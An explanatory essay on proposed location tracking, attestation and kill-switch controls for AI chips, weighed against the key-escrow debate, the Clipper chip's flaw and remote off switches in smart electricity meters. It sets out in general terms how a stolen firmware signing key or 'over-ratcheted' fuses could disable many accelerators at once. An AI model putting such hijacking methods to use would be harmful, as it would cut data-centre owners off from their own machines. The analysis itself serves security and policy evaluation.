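# Mandated remote controls in AI chips as a target for criminals and foreign states

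## AI chips, the keys that govern them and the controls proposed

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-centre processor for training and running AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia. Governments are considering rules that would require these chips to report where they are, prove what they are or stop working without a permit. Each of these features is a built-in control, a function in a chip or its software that lets someone other than the owner track, restrict or disable the chip. Security engineers have objected to similar features since the 1990s, when the dispute was over government access to encrypted messages. They argued that outsiders can steal or abuse a capability meant for one authority.

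### The accelerator and the software that runs it

GPUs began as chips for drawing 3D graphics. They do many simple calculations at once, which neural networks also need. A current data-centre model such as Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors.

Several accelerators usually share a tray inside a server, next to a second tray that holds ordinary processors (CPUs) and main memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an independent study of the H100's security, used a typical machine with eight GPUs and two CPUs. Data centres connect thousands of these servers. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the largest sites then under construction were to house hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

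Firmware is the lowest-level software on the chip. It starts the chip and controls its basic functions. On the H100, it runs on small control processors, separate from the units that do the AI arithmetic. The driver is a program on the server's CPU that applications use to communicate with the GPU. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's driver releases usually contain much of the GPU's firmware, and that the driver loads it onto the GPU during start-up. A driver update can therefore change the firmware that runs on the chip.

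Most servers also contain a management controller, a small second computer with its own memory and network connection. Technicians log in to it remotely to switch the power, read temperatures or install firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) call this access extremely powerful in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper for Nvidia, and warn that in the wrong hands the effects "can be catastrophic". Nvidia's two recent GPU generations, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Blackwell, offer a confidential computing mode that hides a customer's data even from the server's operator, and the management controller cannot reach that data in this mode. According to the white paper, however, the mode does not address denial of service, such as cutting a GPU's power. Someone who controls the server can already stop its accelerators, with or without a mandated control in the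 chip.

### Signatures, secure boot and the device key

Digital signatures let a chip tell its maker's firmware from anyone else's. A signature scheme uses a private signing key to make signatures and a public key that can only check them.

A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows how this works. The signer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. Suppose a fixed public recipe, called a hash, reduces a piece of firmware to the fingerprint 4. The signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and attaches the remainder, 16, as the signature. A chip with the public numbers computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. That matches the fingerprint, so the firmware passes. If someone alters the firmware and its fingerprint becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4 and the check fails. The signer would use the secret 7 to compute the correct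 signature for 5, which is 14.

With numbers this small, anyone could work out the secret 7, because 33 is 3 × 11 and the secret follows from those two factors. Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long, and no publicly known method can factor numbers that size in a practical time. The individual keys in Nvidia's GPUs use elliptic-curve arithmetic instead, but they also pair a secret value for signing with a public value for checking signatures.

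Secure boot applies this check whenever the chip starts. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Nvidia's GPUs run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and the hardware blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset. Gu and colleagues traced the startup sequence on the H100. A small security processor starts first, from code fixed in the silicon, and on some boards a separate chip also checks its firmware. The driver then delivers further firmware with its signatures. The security processor verifies a short first program, which verifies the larger program that will run the GPU's main control processor. Nvidia has published little about how these components interact, so Gu and colleagues had to piece much of this together from patents, the open parts of the driver and intercepted messages. They relied on a forum post by an Nvidia engineer for the overall order.

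Firmware that Nvidia signed two years ago still carries a valid signature, even if someone has since discovered a flaw in it, so an attacker could reinstall the old version and exploit the flaw without any key. Rollback protection prevents this. Nvidia's *Ratcheting*, a guide to the company's automotive chips, describes one method. The chip keeps a version counter in fuses, tiny links that burn permanently, so the counter can rise but never fall. If the software's version number is below the counter, the chip aborts startup. Data-centre products have similar limits. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns users of its secure modes that once they install version 1.8.0 of the firmware for eight-GPU Hopper systems, the company does not support returning to 1.7.1 or earlier.

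The automotive guide also provides for locking the fuses after each start to prevent "malicious over-ratcheting". An outsider who raised the protective counter above the version of every legitimate release could disable the machine, because the chip would then reject all of them.

Nvidia also burns a unique device key into each GPU during manufacture, and only one security processor on the chip can read it. Nvidia signs a certificate for the matching public key, and a chain of further certificates links it to the company's root certificate. An outside party who trusts that root certificate can therefore confirm that a message came from a genuine Nvidia GPU and identify which one. *Ascend-CC* (2024), a design for confidential computing on Huawei's Ascend accelerators, similarly relies on a key that the maker embeds in fuses and on a check at start-up that the maker has signed the firmware.

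A device key authenticates a chip to others, while the signing key authenticates firmware to the chip, so their loss would have very different consequences. A thief who extracted one device key could impersonate one GPU, but a thief with the maker's signing key could sign firmware for every chip that accepts that key. Those chips would accept the firmware as the maker's own, because they check only that the signature is mathematically valid. The holder of the signing key, rather than the chip's owner, therefore controls what the chip will run, even if the owner keeps the machine in a locked room.

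To carry out an attack, someone with the key must also get the firmware onto the machine, for example through the server's management controller or a doctored driver package. An attacker who finds a flaw in the code that checks the firmware may not need a key.

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider could try to enter, read or disturb it. Gu and colleagues measured a small part of the attack surface of Nvidia's H100 GPU. They read the whole block of addresses that the server uses to inspect and configure the GPU, about 4.2 million reads, first in ordinary mode and then in confidential mode. The share that returned non-zero values fell from 7.94% to 0.02%. That still left 1,042 readable fields, and because Nvidia does not publish what each one does, the researchers could not say whether any of them was dangerous. A large attack surface does not show that anyone has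 got in, but every added function is one more thing the designers must get right. A control that depends on an outside authority adds that authority's servers and staff to the attack surface, as well as code on the chip. For this reason, O'Gara and colleagues, who favour research into such controls, suggest confining them to a few well-protected components.

### What governments want from the chips

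The most immediate motive for the proposed controls is smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the restrictions give officials no way to check where a chip goes after the sale or who uses it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a 2025 Financial Times investigation that found Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China covertly in three months. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Nvidia has called the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing power China already has, in a statement quoted in Infobae's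 *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026).

The other motive is to enforce rules on AI itself. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has set up an independent technical way to verify the figures developers report. O'Gara and colleagues consider future agreements between rival states, which would not take each other's word but might accept evidence from the chips. They also think chip owners and sellers could benefit, because inexpensive proof that chips have stayed where they should could spare more countries from export controls.

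The proposals are of three types. Under the first, offline licensing, a chip would work only while it held a permit for a set amount of use, signed and delivered by an organisation called the licence issuer. Once the permit ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until the owner obtained another. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions in its processors, but Ansari judges that off-switches built into AI hardware still need research and development.

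Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the firmware it runs. Cloud customers can already use it to check a remote machine before trusting it with their data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this use for Nvidia's recent hardware. Under the proposals, regulators would receive such statements, which would also cover the chip's work, such as how much computation a training run used.

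Location verification usually relies on timing. A landmark server, whose position is known, sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server, and measurements from several servers can narrow down the area. Ansari considers software-based location verification achievable in the near term. Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to use its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

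O'Gara and colleagues note that the proposed controls might not need new hardware in some cases. Changes to firmware or drivers might be enough, because the controls could build on secure boot and other security features that chips already have. A mandate might then reach chips already in service through the usual update channels.

Much of the engineering work on these mechanisms treats the chip's owner as the adversary. O'Gara and colleagues write that monitoring for compliance implies that the users themselves could be attackers. This is the problem of circumvention, in which the holder of a chip evades the control. In a hijack, somebody else turns the control against the chip's lawful owner. If the law requires such a feature, someone other than the intended authority (the government body or company it is meant for) might be able to use it. A criminal group might want to stop a data centre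 and demand a ransom. A foreign state might prefer to learn where a rival's accelerators are, or to keep the ability to disable them in a crisis.

The Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a means of location tracking or inventory monitoring. It had not become law in early December 2026, but the journalist Maggie Eastland reported then that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. The Act would let officials locate a chip but would not give them a way to disable it. Infobae reports that one of its sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, plans a stricter bill for 2027 under which advanced processors would need a licence to operate.

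## The key-escrow argument, premise by premise

In April 1993 the US government proposed Clipper, an encryption chip for phones and computers. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Officials worried that cheap encryption would make wiretaps useless. Clipper would give the public strong encryption but still let police listen to a call if they had legal authority.

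Key escrow is the storage of copies of decryption keys so that a government can read encrypted data. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), Matt Blaze, a cryptographer who tested the Clipper key-escrow system, explains how it worked. Two Clipper devices agreed on a new key for each conversation. Before they would decrypt anything, they exchanged a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It held the sending chip's serial number and a copy of the conversation's key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Two government agencies each held one share of every chip's own key. To decrypt a recorded call, police read the serial number from the field, obtained both shares of that chip's key and used it to recover the conversation's key.

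AT&T was the only company to build a full product around Clipper, and the US government dropped key escrow around 2000. But demands for access to encrypted data continued in new forms, and much the same group of cryptographers and engineers answered them. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) examined the schemes that followed Clipper. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) replied to the FBI's director and the British prime minister, who both wanted companies to guarantee police access to encrypted messages and phones. It uses the term "exceptional access" for any built-in means by which a government can reach protected data. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) examined client-side scanning, in which a program on a phone checks photos or messages against a list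 of forbidden material before the phone encrypts them.

Ten people signed all three texts. Their agreement over 24 years is therefore one group's considered view rather than three independent findings.

None of the texts sets out a numbered argument, but together they supply six premises:

1. The control creates a path that would not otherwise exist.
2. It must work without the owner's consent, quickly and at scale, so many people and systems must be able to use it.
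3. The secrets behind it sit in a few places, so they repay a large effort to steal them.
4. It adds complexity, and complex protocols hide flaws.
5. Once one government has it, others will demand it.
6. A breach is hard to detect or undo.

The premises might support a weak conclusion, that a system with such a control is riskier than the same system without it, or a strong one, that no acceptable design exists.

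### A path outside the owner's control

Abelson and colleagues wrote in 1997 that escrow opens "a new and fast path to the recovery of data that never existed before". They did not object to all spare keys. A company may want one for its own stored files in case an employee loses the original or leaves. The person who hands out the spare usually knows the person asking for it, and nobody needs to hide the request from the employee. Government escrow gives the key to a stranger and hides its use from the owner. They argued that this removes "the first line of defense against misuse", because the owner has the most reason to watch for misuse and can no longer do so.

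Client-side scanning uses no spare key and leaves the encryption intact, but Abelson and colleagues found the same problem with it in 2021 and thought it worse. A wiretap reaches only what a person sends to somebody else, while a scanner on a phone could reach notes and photos that never leave it. A scanner built to look for images of child abuse could also search for pictures of a banned religious leader once someone added them to its list. Antivirus programs search a device too, but for its owner. The proposed chip controls are more like client-side scanning than like Clipper, because they also run on the device and serve somebody other than its owner.

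Premise 1 is true almost by definition if only the owner could reach the data before. It is weaker for a device whose maker can already change its software remotely, because the new control may only expand access that already exists.

### Two hours, day or night

Much of the 1997 argument concerns demands that governments had made. US regulations required holders of escrowed keys to answer a police request within two hours, at any time of day, and a British proposal allowed one hour. The United States had over 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might send such requests, and agencies abroad would want access too.

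For each request, the key holder would have to confirm the officer's identity, the court order, the target and the period the order covered. It would then have to recover the key, deliver it securely and keep a record. A two-hour deadline would leave little time to look into anything suspicious. Requests from strangers would also need some form of electronic identification, so a criminal who stole one officer's signing key could use it to request many other people's decryption keys. Abelson and colleagues doubted that many secure systems could work on this scale even if the deadline were a full day.

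The speed of access also affects how well anyone can protect the keys. Engineers normally keep very valuable keys offline, or divide them among several people so that no one can use them alone. Abelson and colleagues argued in 2015 that police demands for rapid access would make both precautions impractical.

Premise 2 therefore depends on what a law requires. "The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" acknowledged this in 1997, describing the difficulties as "a function of the basic government access requirements". In 2018 two designers tried to change the requirements. Both excluded message interception and covered only locked phones already in police possession.

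Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, proposed that each phone encrypt its own passcode with a public key from its maker. Police with a warrant would read the encrypted passcode off the phone and send it to the maker, which would decrypt it with a private key kept in a vault. Unlocking a phone this way would also permanently freeze it, so nobody could alter its contents or use it normally again.

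In a design by Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, the phone stores the spare passcode in a component that ordinary software cannot read. Police would need to hold the phone through a waiting period and get the maker's authorisation, which would work only on that phone.

Under either design, unlike Clipper, a remote attacker gains nothing without the phone. Neither design reduces the number of people entitled to request an unlock. Three years earlier, Abelson and colleagues had considered a similar scheme, in which the maker unlocks a seized phone on request. They asked how a maker could hold reliable credentials for thousands of agencies around the world and be sure that an agency lawfully held the phone. These questions apply to both 2018 designs. Requiring possession of the phone limits what an impostor can do with a false request, but it does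 not help the maker recognise that the request is false.

### Secrets worth a large effort to steal

The 1997 report describes the simplest possible escrow system. Every device encrypts a copy of its keys with one public key, and one recovery centre holds the matching private key. Engineers could check such a system thoroughly, and might even prove it secure under certain assumptions. But a thief who took the private key could expose every user, and the centre would put that key at some risk each time it answered a request. According to Abelson and colleagues, several commercial products already used almost exactly this design.

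A designer can limit the damage from one theft by giving each user a separate key, but the centre then has to create and distribute them all. The designer can also split a key between two agents, but this at least doubles the agents' costs, and the parts still have to be combined somewhere before police can use the key. Steps that weaken premise 3 therefore tend to strengthen premise 4, because they make the system more complicated.

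Abelson and colleagues cited two thefts as evidence that attackers go after central stores. In 2011 intruders took the secret starting values for the login tokens that the security company RSA sold to its customers. Others later stole personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, on which many federal agencies relied. The two cases show that attackers will work hard to break into a central store, but neither involved a government access key, so they do not show how often attackers would succeed in stealing one.

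The lists of forbidden material used for scanning can be targets, just as keys can. If scanning became universal, Abelson and colleagues argued, foreign states would have an enormous incentive to subvert the organisations that compile these lists. Apple had tried to prevent this in its August 2021 proposal to scan photos bound for its iCloud storage service. An image would go on the list only if child-safety organisations in two jurisdictions had supplied it. Apple would learn nothing until a phone had at least thirty matches, and a human reviewer would then check them. Abelson and colleagues agreed that the two-jurisdiction rule made an attack harder. But two allied states could submit the same image (they suggested Russia and Belarus), and Apple could drop the rule under pressure.

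Ozzie replied to premise 3 that phone makers have long protected keys of similar value, the ones that sign their software updates. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who co-wrote the 2015 paper, answered that the whole design depended on makers defending extremely valuable keys against the most capable attackers. The 1997 point about repeated use also weakens Ozzie's reply, because police would want phones unlocked far more often than a maker signs a new operating system.

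Savage's design better limits the damage from stolen secrets. A thief who had the maker's authorisation secrets would still have to obtain each phone and wait to unlock it, so the damage would grow only with the number of phones obtained.

In 2019 a working group at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute, published principles for judging proposals on access to phones. According to Abelson and colleagues, its members included former senior officials from the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), along with Susan Landau and Ronald Rivest, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper. One principle is that a means of opening one phone should be useful only for that phone, for example because "there is no master secret key to use". The group thus treated concentration as a fault that a designer might avoid. Ozzie's vault does not easily meet this condition,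 but Savage's design comes closer.

The 1997 report also compares the theft of two kinds of key. Certification authorities vouch for people's identities online by signing certificates. A thief who steals an authority's signing key can forge certificates, which the report calls the only direct damage. Stealing an escrow agent's key, by contrast, may expose the secrets of every user who relied on that agent. The proposed chip controls mostly rely on signing keys, so the damage from a theft would depend on what a chip does after accepting a forged signature.

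### Complexity and the flaw in Clipper

Even simple encryption products often have flaws that an attacker can exploit. Abelson and colleagues argued in 1997 that escrow makes this problem much worse, because it adds new parties, new keys and conflicting requirements. Ordinary encryption has to keep out everyone except the recipient. An escrowed system must also let in a third party without the user's knowledge, while keeping out everyone who resembles that third party. Abelson and colleagues thought any such system would probably contain at least one weakness that let unauthorised people recover data.

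Their main example was Clipper itself. In 1994 Blaze, then at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, experimented with an NSA encryption card whose chip was closely related to Clipper. Using only the card's standard interface, he found that a user could communicate with other escrowed devices at the cipher's full strength while making the access field useless to police. He did not break the cipher or obtain any escrowed keys, and his finding gave outsiders no way to read anyone else's messages.

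Blaze had therefore found a way to circumvent Clipper's key escrow. His finding supports premise 4, because one of the world's most advanced cryptographic organisations had missed a flaw in the feature that justified the chip's design. It is not evidence that a criminal could have hijacked Clipper and turned it against its users.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology replied that the basic design objective "was met". NIST (1994) described that objective as very secure communication that still allowed lawful wiretaps. This was correct for users who did not tamper with the device, and Blaze had not claimed otherwise. He later wrote that escrow would probably have failed even with a stronger mechanism. The database of keys would have attracted eavesdroppers, and Clipper required a special chip to do what ordinary software could increasingly do at almost no cost.

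Frankel and Yung's *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* also reports attacks on Clipper and on several rival escrow designs, including one that ran entirely in software. It is still a little unclear how common such flaws were, because the group's own statements differ. In 1997 it wrote that most escrow proposals so far had turned out to have weaknesses. In 2015 it wrote that all the openly proposed ones of that period had major flaws, but the journal version, *Keys under doormats* (2015), limited this claim to the proposals the authors knew of.

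Flaws can also go undiscovered for years even when the design or code is public. Abelson and colleagues cite a well-known protocol for confirming identities that was published in 1978. A researcher found a security flaw in it 17 years later. Heartbleed, a simple programming error in software that about two-thirds of websites used for encryption, went unnoticed for two years and left 17% of all websites open to data theft.

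Inspection may not help much against flaws hidden on purpose. Abelson and colleagues retell a story about Robert Morris, chief scientist of the NSA's computer security centre, who was sure his staff could find any trap in a program of under 10,000 lines. They failed to find the ones that a colleague at another laboratory had planted in a program of fewer than 3,000.

Apple's scanning proposal was a more recent test, with strong engineers and a published design. Outsiders recovered the program that reduced each photo to a short fingerprint in barely two weeks. Within 48 hours of the recovered program's publication, others had produced harmless images whose fingerprints matched those of different pictures. Apple had planned for false matches, with a threshold of thirty matches, a second check on its own servers and a human reviewer, but it still delayed the launch.

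Heartbleed and the 1978 protocol, neither of which involved government access, show that security software in general contains hidden flaws. A mandated control would be more such software, and its danger depends on how much it adds to the system. A worldwide escrow network with thousands of agencies and products adds a great deal, while a small function in one component of a chip might add little. O'Gara and colleagues in effect answer this premise by arguing that any chip controls should be confined to a few well-protected components.

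### Other governments

Abelson and colleagues wrote in 2015 that "the greatest impediment to exceptional access may be jurisdiction". Britain was preparing a law that would bind US companies, and China had hinted at a similar demand. If a British developer's messaging app had users in China, would the developer have to give Chinese police access? Somebody would have to decide which countries respected the rule of law enough to take part.

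Separate keys for each country do not solve this, because people carry phones across borders. Installing a local key at the border would also give guards a chance to install spyware.

By 2021 Abelson and colleagues could cite Apple's conduct. The company had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to centres controlled by a state-owned firm and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. The group concluded that companies will in practice comply with the demands of countries where they have large sales or employ staff.

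This premise is a forecast about politics, and the evidence supports only part of it. Apple's record shows that companies give way when a government insists, but not that a mandate in one country causes the demand in another. China required scanning software on all new PCs in 2009, long before Apple or any Western government had a concrete scanning design to copy. A state that wants a control may ask for it without a precedent. But a working mechanism already installed in every device makes the demand easier to meet, and the company can no longer claim that it is unable to comply.

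Ozzie's and Savage's designs offer little protection against this. Both protect a phone from people who do not have it, but foreign police or border guards can seize a visitor's phone as easily as the visitor's own government can. The maker would still have to choose which governments to help. A foreign state that forces the maker to act may be as dangerous to the owner as one that steals the maker's keys.

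### Breaches that go unnoticed or cannot be reversed

Governments wanted escrow to work without the owner's knowledge, and that secrecy would also help an intruder. Abelson and colleagues added that features meant for secret use are harder to test. In Greece, intruders used a telephone switch's wiretapping function to listen to about 100 senior officials for ten months before anyone noticed.

With scanning, the list is secret as well. The public cannot check what a phone is searching for, because nobody may publish images of child abuse. If a state added a political photograph to the list, outsiders might see no sign of it. Abelson and colleagues point out that even an auditor would have to trust that the listed material was what its suppliers claimed.

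A breach of an escrow system is also hard to undo. Many messaging systems now use forward secrecy, creating a new key for each exchange and deleting it afterwards. An intruder who breaks in on Tuesday cannot read Monday's messages, because their keys no longer exist. Escrow requires somebody to keep the means of recovering those keys, possibly for years. During that time, as Abelson and colleagues noted, the holder might relax its security, go bankrupt or end up in the hands of a competitor. If the holder's own key leaks, everything that depended on it is permanently open. This part of the premise concerns secrets, which cannot be made secret again once they leak, and a machine that someone has switched off presents a different problem.

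Flaws in the control itself can be slow to fix, whatever the control does. "Keys Under Doormats" (2015) describes fixing security faults in hardware already in use as expensive and often infeasible. It also gives an example of a mandated weakness that remained after the mandate ended. In the 1990s, US export rules forced software makers to support weak encryption in products for foreign customers. The rules had largely ended by 2000, but websites kept supporting the weak encryption to avoid losing visitors with old software, and researchers were still finding vulnerabilities from it around 2015.

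Designers can make access easier to detect. Ozzie proposed that a phone freeze when police open it, so its owner would know it had been opened. Savage's waiting period would force an intruder to keep the phone long enough for its owner to notice it was missing. The Carnegie group asked more generally that every use leave a record that overseers can check, and that the owner eventually learn of it. Premise 6 is therefore strongest against controls that must work in secret, and governments may not need secrecy to check where a chip is or whether its permit is valid.

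### From more risk to no acceptable design

In 1997 the group drew the weak conclusion, that key recovery systems are "inherently less secure" than similar systems without the feature. It expressly declined to condemn any particular proposal and said only that the risks and costs "may ultimately prove unacceptable". In 2015 it called the proposals of the day "unworkable in practice", but it also complained that no government had published a testable specification. It asked legislators to reject the idea unless someone produced a concrete design and answered a long list of questions.

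Abelson and colleagues reached the strong conclusion in 2021, when they found "no design space" for scanning that would substantially benefit law enforcement without unduly risking the security of law-abiding people.

A hypothetical example shows how far apart the two conclusions are. Suppose an outsider has a 1.0% chance of breaking into a system in a given year, and a new control raises this to 1.1%. That increase is enough to make the weak conclusion true. If a break-in costs $500 million, the control adds an expected loss of $500,000 a year, which a government might gladly accept for a control that worked. Now suppose the control also lets one theft open every device at once, so that a break-in costs $50 billion. The extra 0.1 percentage points alone then add an expected loss of $50 million a year, and the original 1.0% chance may also carry the higher cost if the same break-in now exposes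 the control's keys.

Premise 1 nearly establishes the weak conclusion by itself, as long as the new path does not replace a more dangerous one. The other premises affect the size of the risk. Wide access, complexity and demands from other governments mainly make a breach more likely, while slow detection and repair increase the damage it does. Concentrated secrets do both, because they attract stronger attackers and give them more when they succeed.

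The strong conclusion requires a rough estimate of the risk and of what the control would achieve, and evidence that no other design would do better. Most of this is a matter of fact, and the facts differ from one control to another. The statute specifies how fast a control must work and who may use it, and the design shows whether the secrets are concentrated. Estimates of how hard attackers will try to get those secrets, and of how common hidden flaws are, have to come from experience. What other governments will demand can only be predicted. The word "unduly" leaves open how much risk is too much, which is a value judgement.

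The benefits of escrow are also open to dispute. In 1992 the FBI warned that within three years no more than 40% of its wiretaps might be intelligible, but Abelson and colleagues observe that this did not happen. Blaze cites official figures for a single year in which US investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and still got the evidence every time. If escrow would have gained so little, even a small added risk was hard to justify. But Blaze's figures are from around 2010 and cover only wiretaps, not locked phones, and they don't show whether a chip control would stop smuggling.

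In 2018 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a framework for evaluating access proposals, which would have little use if every proposal were bound to fail. The Carnegie principles also assume that some proposals could pass. One principle is that a capability should "not appreciably decrease cybersecurity for the public at large", which allows for some added risk. Abelson and colleagues read this strictly, arguing that scanning software on every device would violate the principle even if it lay dormant until a court issued a warrant, because attackers could exploit it on anyone's phone. Read that way, the principle would rule out nearly every built-in control, including the phone-access features that the Carnegie group had in mind.

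The 2021 paper makes its strong claim about one technology, client-side scanning, and supports it mainly with Apple's failure to make that technology safe with some of the best engineers in the field. That is good evidence against client-side scanning, but one failed attempt cannot rule out every other design. The paper does not entirely rule out a workable product either. It recommends that any vendor claiming to have one submit it to rigorous public review before a government considers requiring it.

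In 2015 Abelson and colleagues compared exceptional access to requiring every aeroplane to accept control from the ground. They wrote that this might be welcome during a hijacking, but that the complexity and risks are so large that nobody takes the idea seriously. An AI chip that stops when its permit runs out is more like that aeroplane than like a tapped telephone, because the control acts on the machine instead of reading its secrets. The texts contain no other comparison of this kind, and Abelson and colleagues did not work through this one.

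## How disabling a machine differs from reading its secrets

In security engineering, confidentiality means keeping data from outsiders, and availability means keeping a system usable by its owner. Key escrow threatens confidentiality, while a kill switch, which lets an outside party make a chip stop working, threatens availability. Some arguments against escrow are weaker when applied to a kill switch, and at least one is stronger.

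Someone who steals an escrowed key can read messages for years without the victim knowing, whereas a data-centre operator whose accelerators all stop will know within minutes. But a thief can hold a shutdown key for years, and the chips' owner will see nothing unusual until the command arrives. Someone who stops only a few chips a week may also go unnoticed for a while, because accelerators sometimes break down for ordinary reasons.

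Shutting down a chip doesn't expose past data, because whoever sends the command learns nothing from it about the chip's earlier work. The loss from a shutdown starts when the chip stops and grows with every idle hour.

A stopped chip can often work normally again once its owner obtains a valid command, permit or copy of the firmware. How long recovery takes depends on how the attacker stopped the chip and who still controls the keys. If the attacker burned the chip's fuses, as in the "over-ratcheting" that Nvidia's automotive guide warns about, the owner might have to replace the chip.

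A single misuse of a kill switch can do more harm than a single misuse of escrow. An eavesdropper needs time to collect and read messages, but a shutdown command needs no further work and can go to every chip at once. Data centres keep spare machines because equipment normally fails a piece at a time. If ten servers each have an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day, the chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. If one command can stop all ten, along with the spares, the chance of losing all ten is at least as high as the chance that someone sends the command.

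### An off switch in every electricity meter

*Who controls the off switch?* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2010) examines this problem for household electricity meters. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, also signed all three texts on exceptional access, so the paper extends that group's argument rather than independently confirming it.

Energy companies wanted smart meters they could switch off remotely, mainly so they could move non-paying customers to prepayment without court orders and home visits. Britain planned to replace 47 million meters, according to *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), a summary on the Cambridge group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper. The government also planned to route all the meters' messages through one central facility.

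In the paper's "nightmare scenario", an attacker takes over that facility and commands every meter to cut the supply. A second command changes the meters' cryptographic keys to values the energy companies do not know. This causes most of the lasting damage, because the companies can no longer switch the power back on. Electricians and householders have to bypass the meters by hand. Millions of homes lose power for days or weeks, and people die from cold, failed medical equipment or accidental electrocution. Replacing the meters takes years.

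Anderson and Fuloria reported no case of anyone doing this. Costache, Tudor and colleagues (2011) studied remote meter shutoff a year later, but also only in theory and by simulation. The scenario is still a reasonable warning, because it needs only functions that the designers intended to include. A bad software update could also cause it without an attacker. An internet company can repair 100 routers disabled by such an update in a few hours, but the same mistake in 8 million electricity meters would be a catastrophe.

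One remedy would be to make each meter give its customer 14 days' notice before switching to prepayment, so that a mass attack would become obvious well before anyone lost power. But during a shortage, a supplier may need to cut demand without waiting two weeks. An attacker could also avoid the off command by setting the price so high that customers' credit ran out.

Another remedy is shared control, an idea that Anderson and Fuloria took from nuclear weapons. Suppose each meter accepts the keys of all six large British suppliers. If someone steals one supplier's key, its customers can register with another supplier and get their power back. But a thief with any one of the six keys could take over any meter in the country. The paper therefore suggests that two companies, or a company and the regulator, should have to act together.

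The regulator's equipment could also limit such takeovers to a few thousand a day. At 4,000 a day, an attacker would need 1,000 days to reach a supplier's four million customers. A legitimate rescue would take just as long unless the regulator could lift the limit in an emergency, in which case attackers would try to lift it too.

Anderson and Fuloria also recommended a backup key, kept offline in a vault, that could override a stolen one. They acknowledged that storing it safely would raise the same problems as key escrow, and suggested requiring the regulator to ask a court for the key.

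Their simplest proposal was to replace compulsory cut-offs during shortages with higher prices. A supplier could raise a customer's price from 15p to 150p per unit for two hours and let the customer decide what to turn off. This would remove much of the opportunity for attack, because the control would no longer turn anything off directly. A chip control meant to stop smugglers could hardly work this way, because a smuggler would pay the higher price.

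### When one defence weakens another

If every electricity meter had an emergency "on" switch, householders could quickly restore their power after an outsider hijacked the meters and cut it off. Anderson and Fuloria rejected this idea because criminals could use the switch to get electricity without paying.

Chip controls have the same conflict. To stop a smuggler from removing a control, the designer can put it in signed firmware that the chip must load before it will run. But if an attacker hijacks the control, the lawful owner can't remove it either and has to wait for help from the maker or the licence issuer. The law may add to the difficulty. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an early version of the Chip Security Act would require exporters to notify the US Commerce Department of credible information that someone had tampered with a chip to get around its security mechanism.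 That description would cover an owner who disabled a hijacked control for a legitimate reason.

A flaw may also help only one kind of attacker. Blaze's method for defeating Clipper let users get around the government's back door but let no outsider in, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Act, cites Clipper as a warning and writes that its flaw "allowed unauthorized access" through the back door. An attack that requires opening the chip in a laboratory is useful to a smuggler who has the chip, but of little use to a criminal on another continent. A fault that lets any program on the server rewrite the control's firmware could help both.

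Some compromises limit both problems. Prepayment meters commonly have a red button that releases about 20 extra units of electricity, which is enough to keep a household going until it can buy more credit but gains a cheat little. A chip could similarly keep running for a fixed period after an order to stop, although smugglers would get the same extra time as victims. A daily limit on the number of chips that can be stopped would hinder a hijacker much more than an authority trying to stop one smuggled shipment. Better protection for signing keys need not help smugglers.

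### Four questions about a control

Controls differ in how much a hijacker could do with them. Four questions bring out most of the differences:

1. Does the control only report, or can it act on the chip?
2. Does it accept commands from outside, or only check a permit?
3. If it loses contact with the authority, does the chip stop or keep working?
4. Does one secret cover one chip or all of them?

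A control that only reports can leak information, perhaps without the owner ever noticing, while one that can act on the chip can also disable it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy conflates the two when it says that, in effect, chip makers "would install a kill switch" under the Act. The bill it describes would only direct officials to study ways of degrading or disabling chips. The Center also warns that attackers could use a location function as an entry point to disable the chip. This is possible if the location code has broad control over the rest of the chip, but an intruder gains much less if the code can only sign a reply to a challenge.

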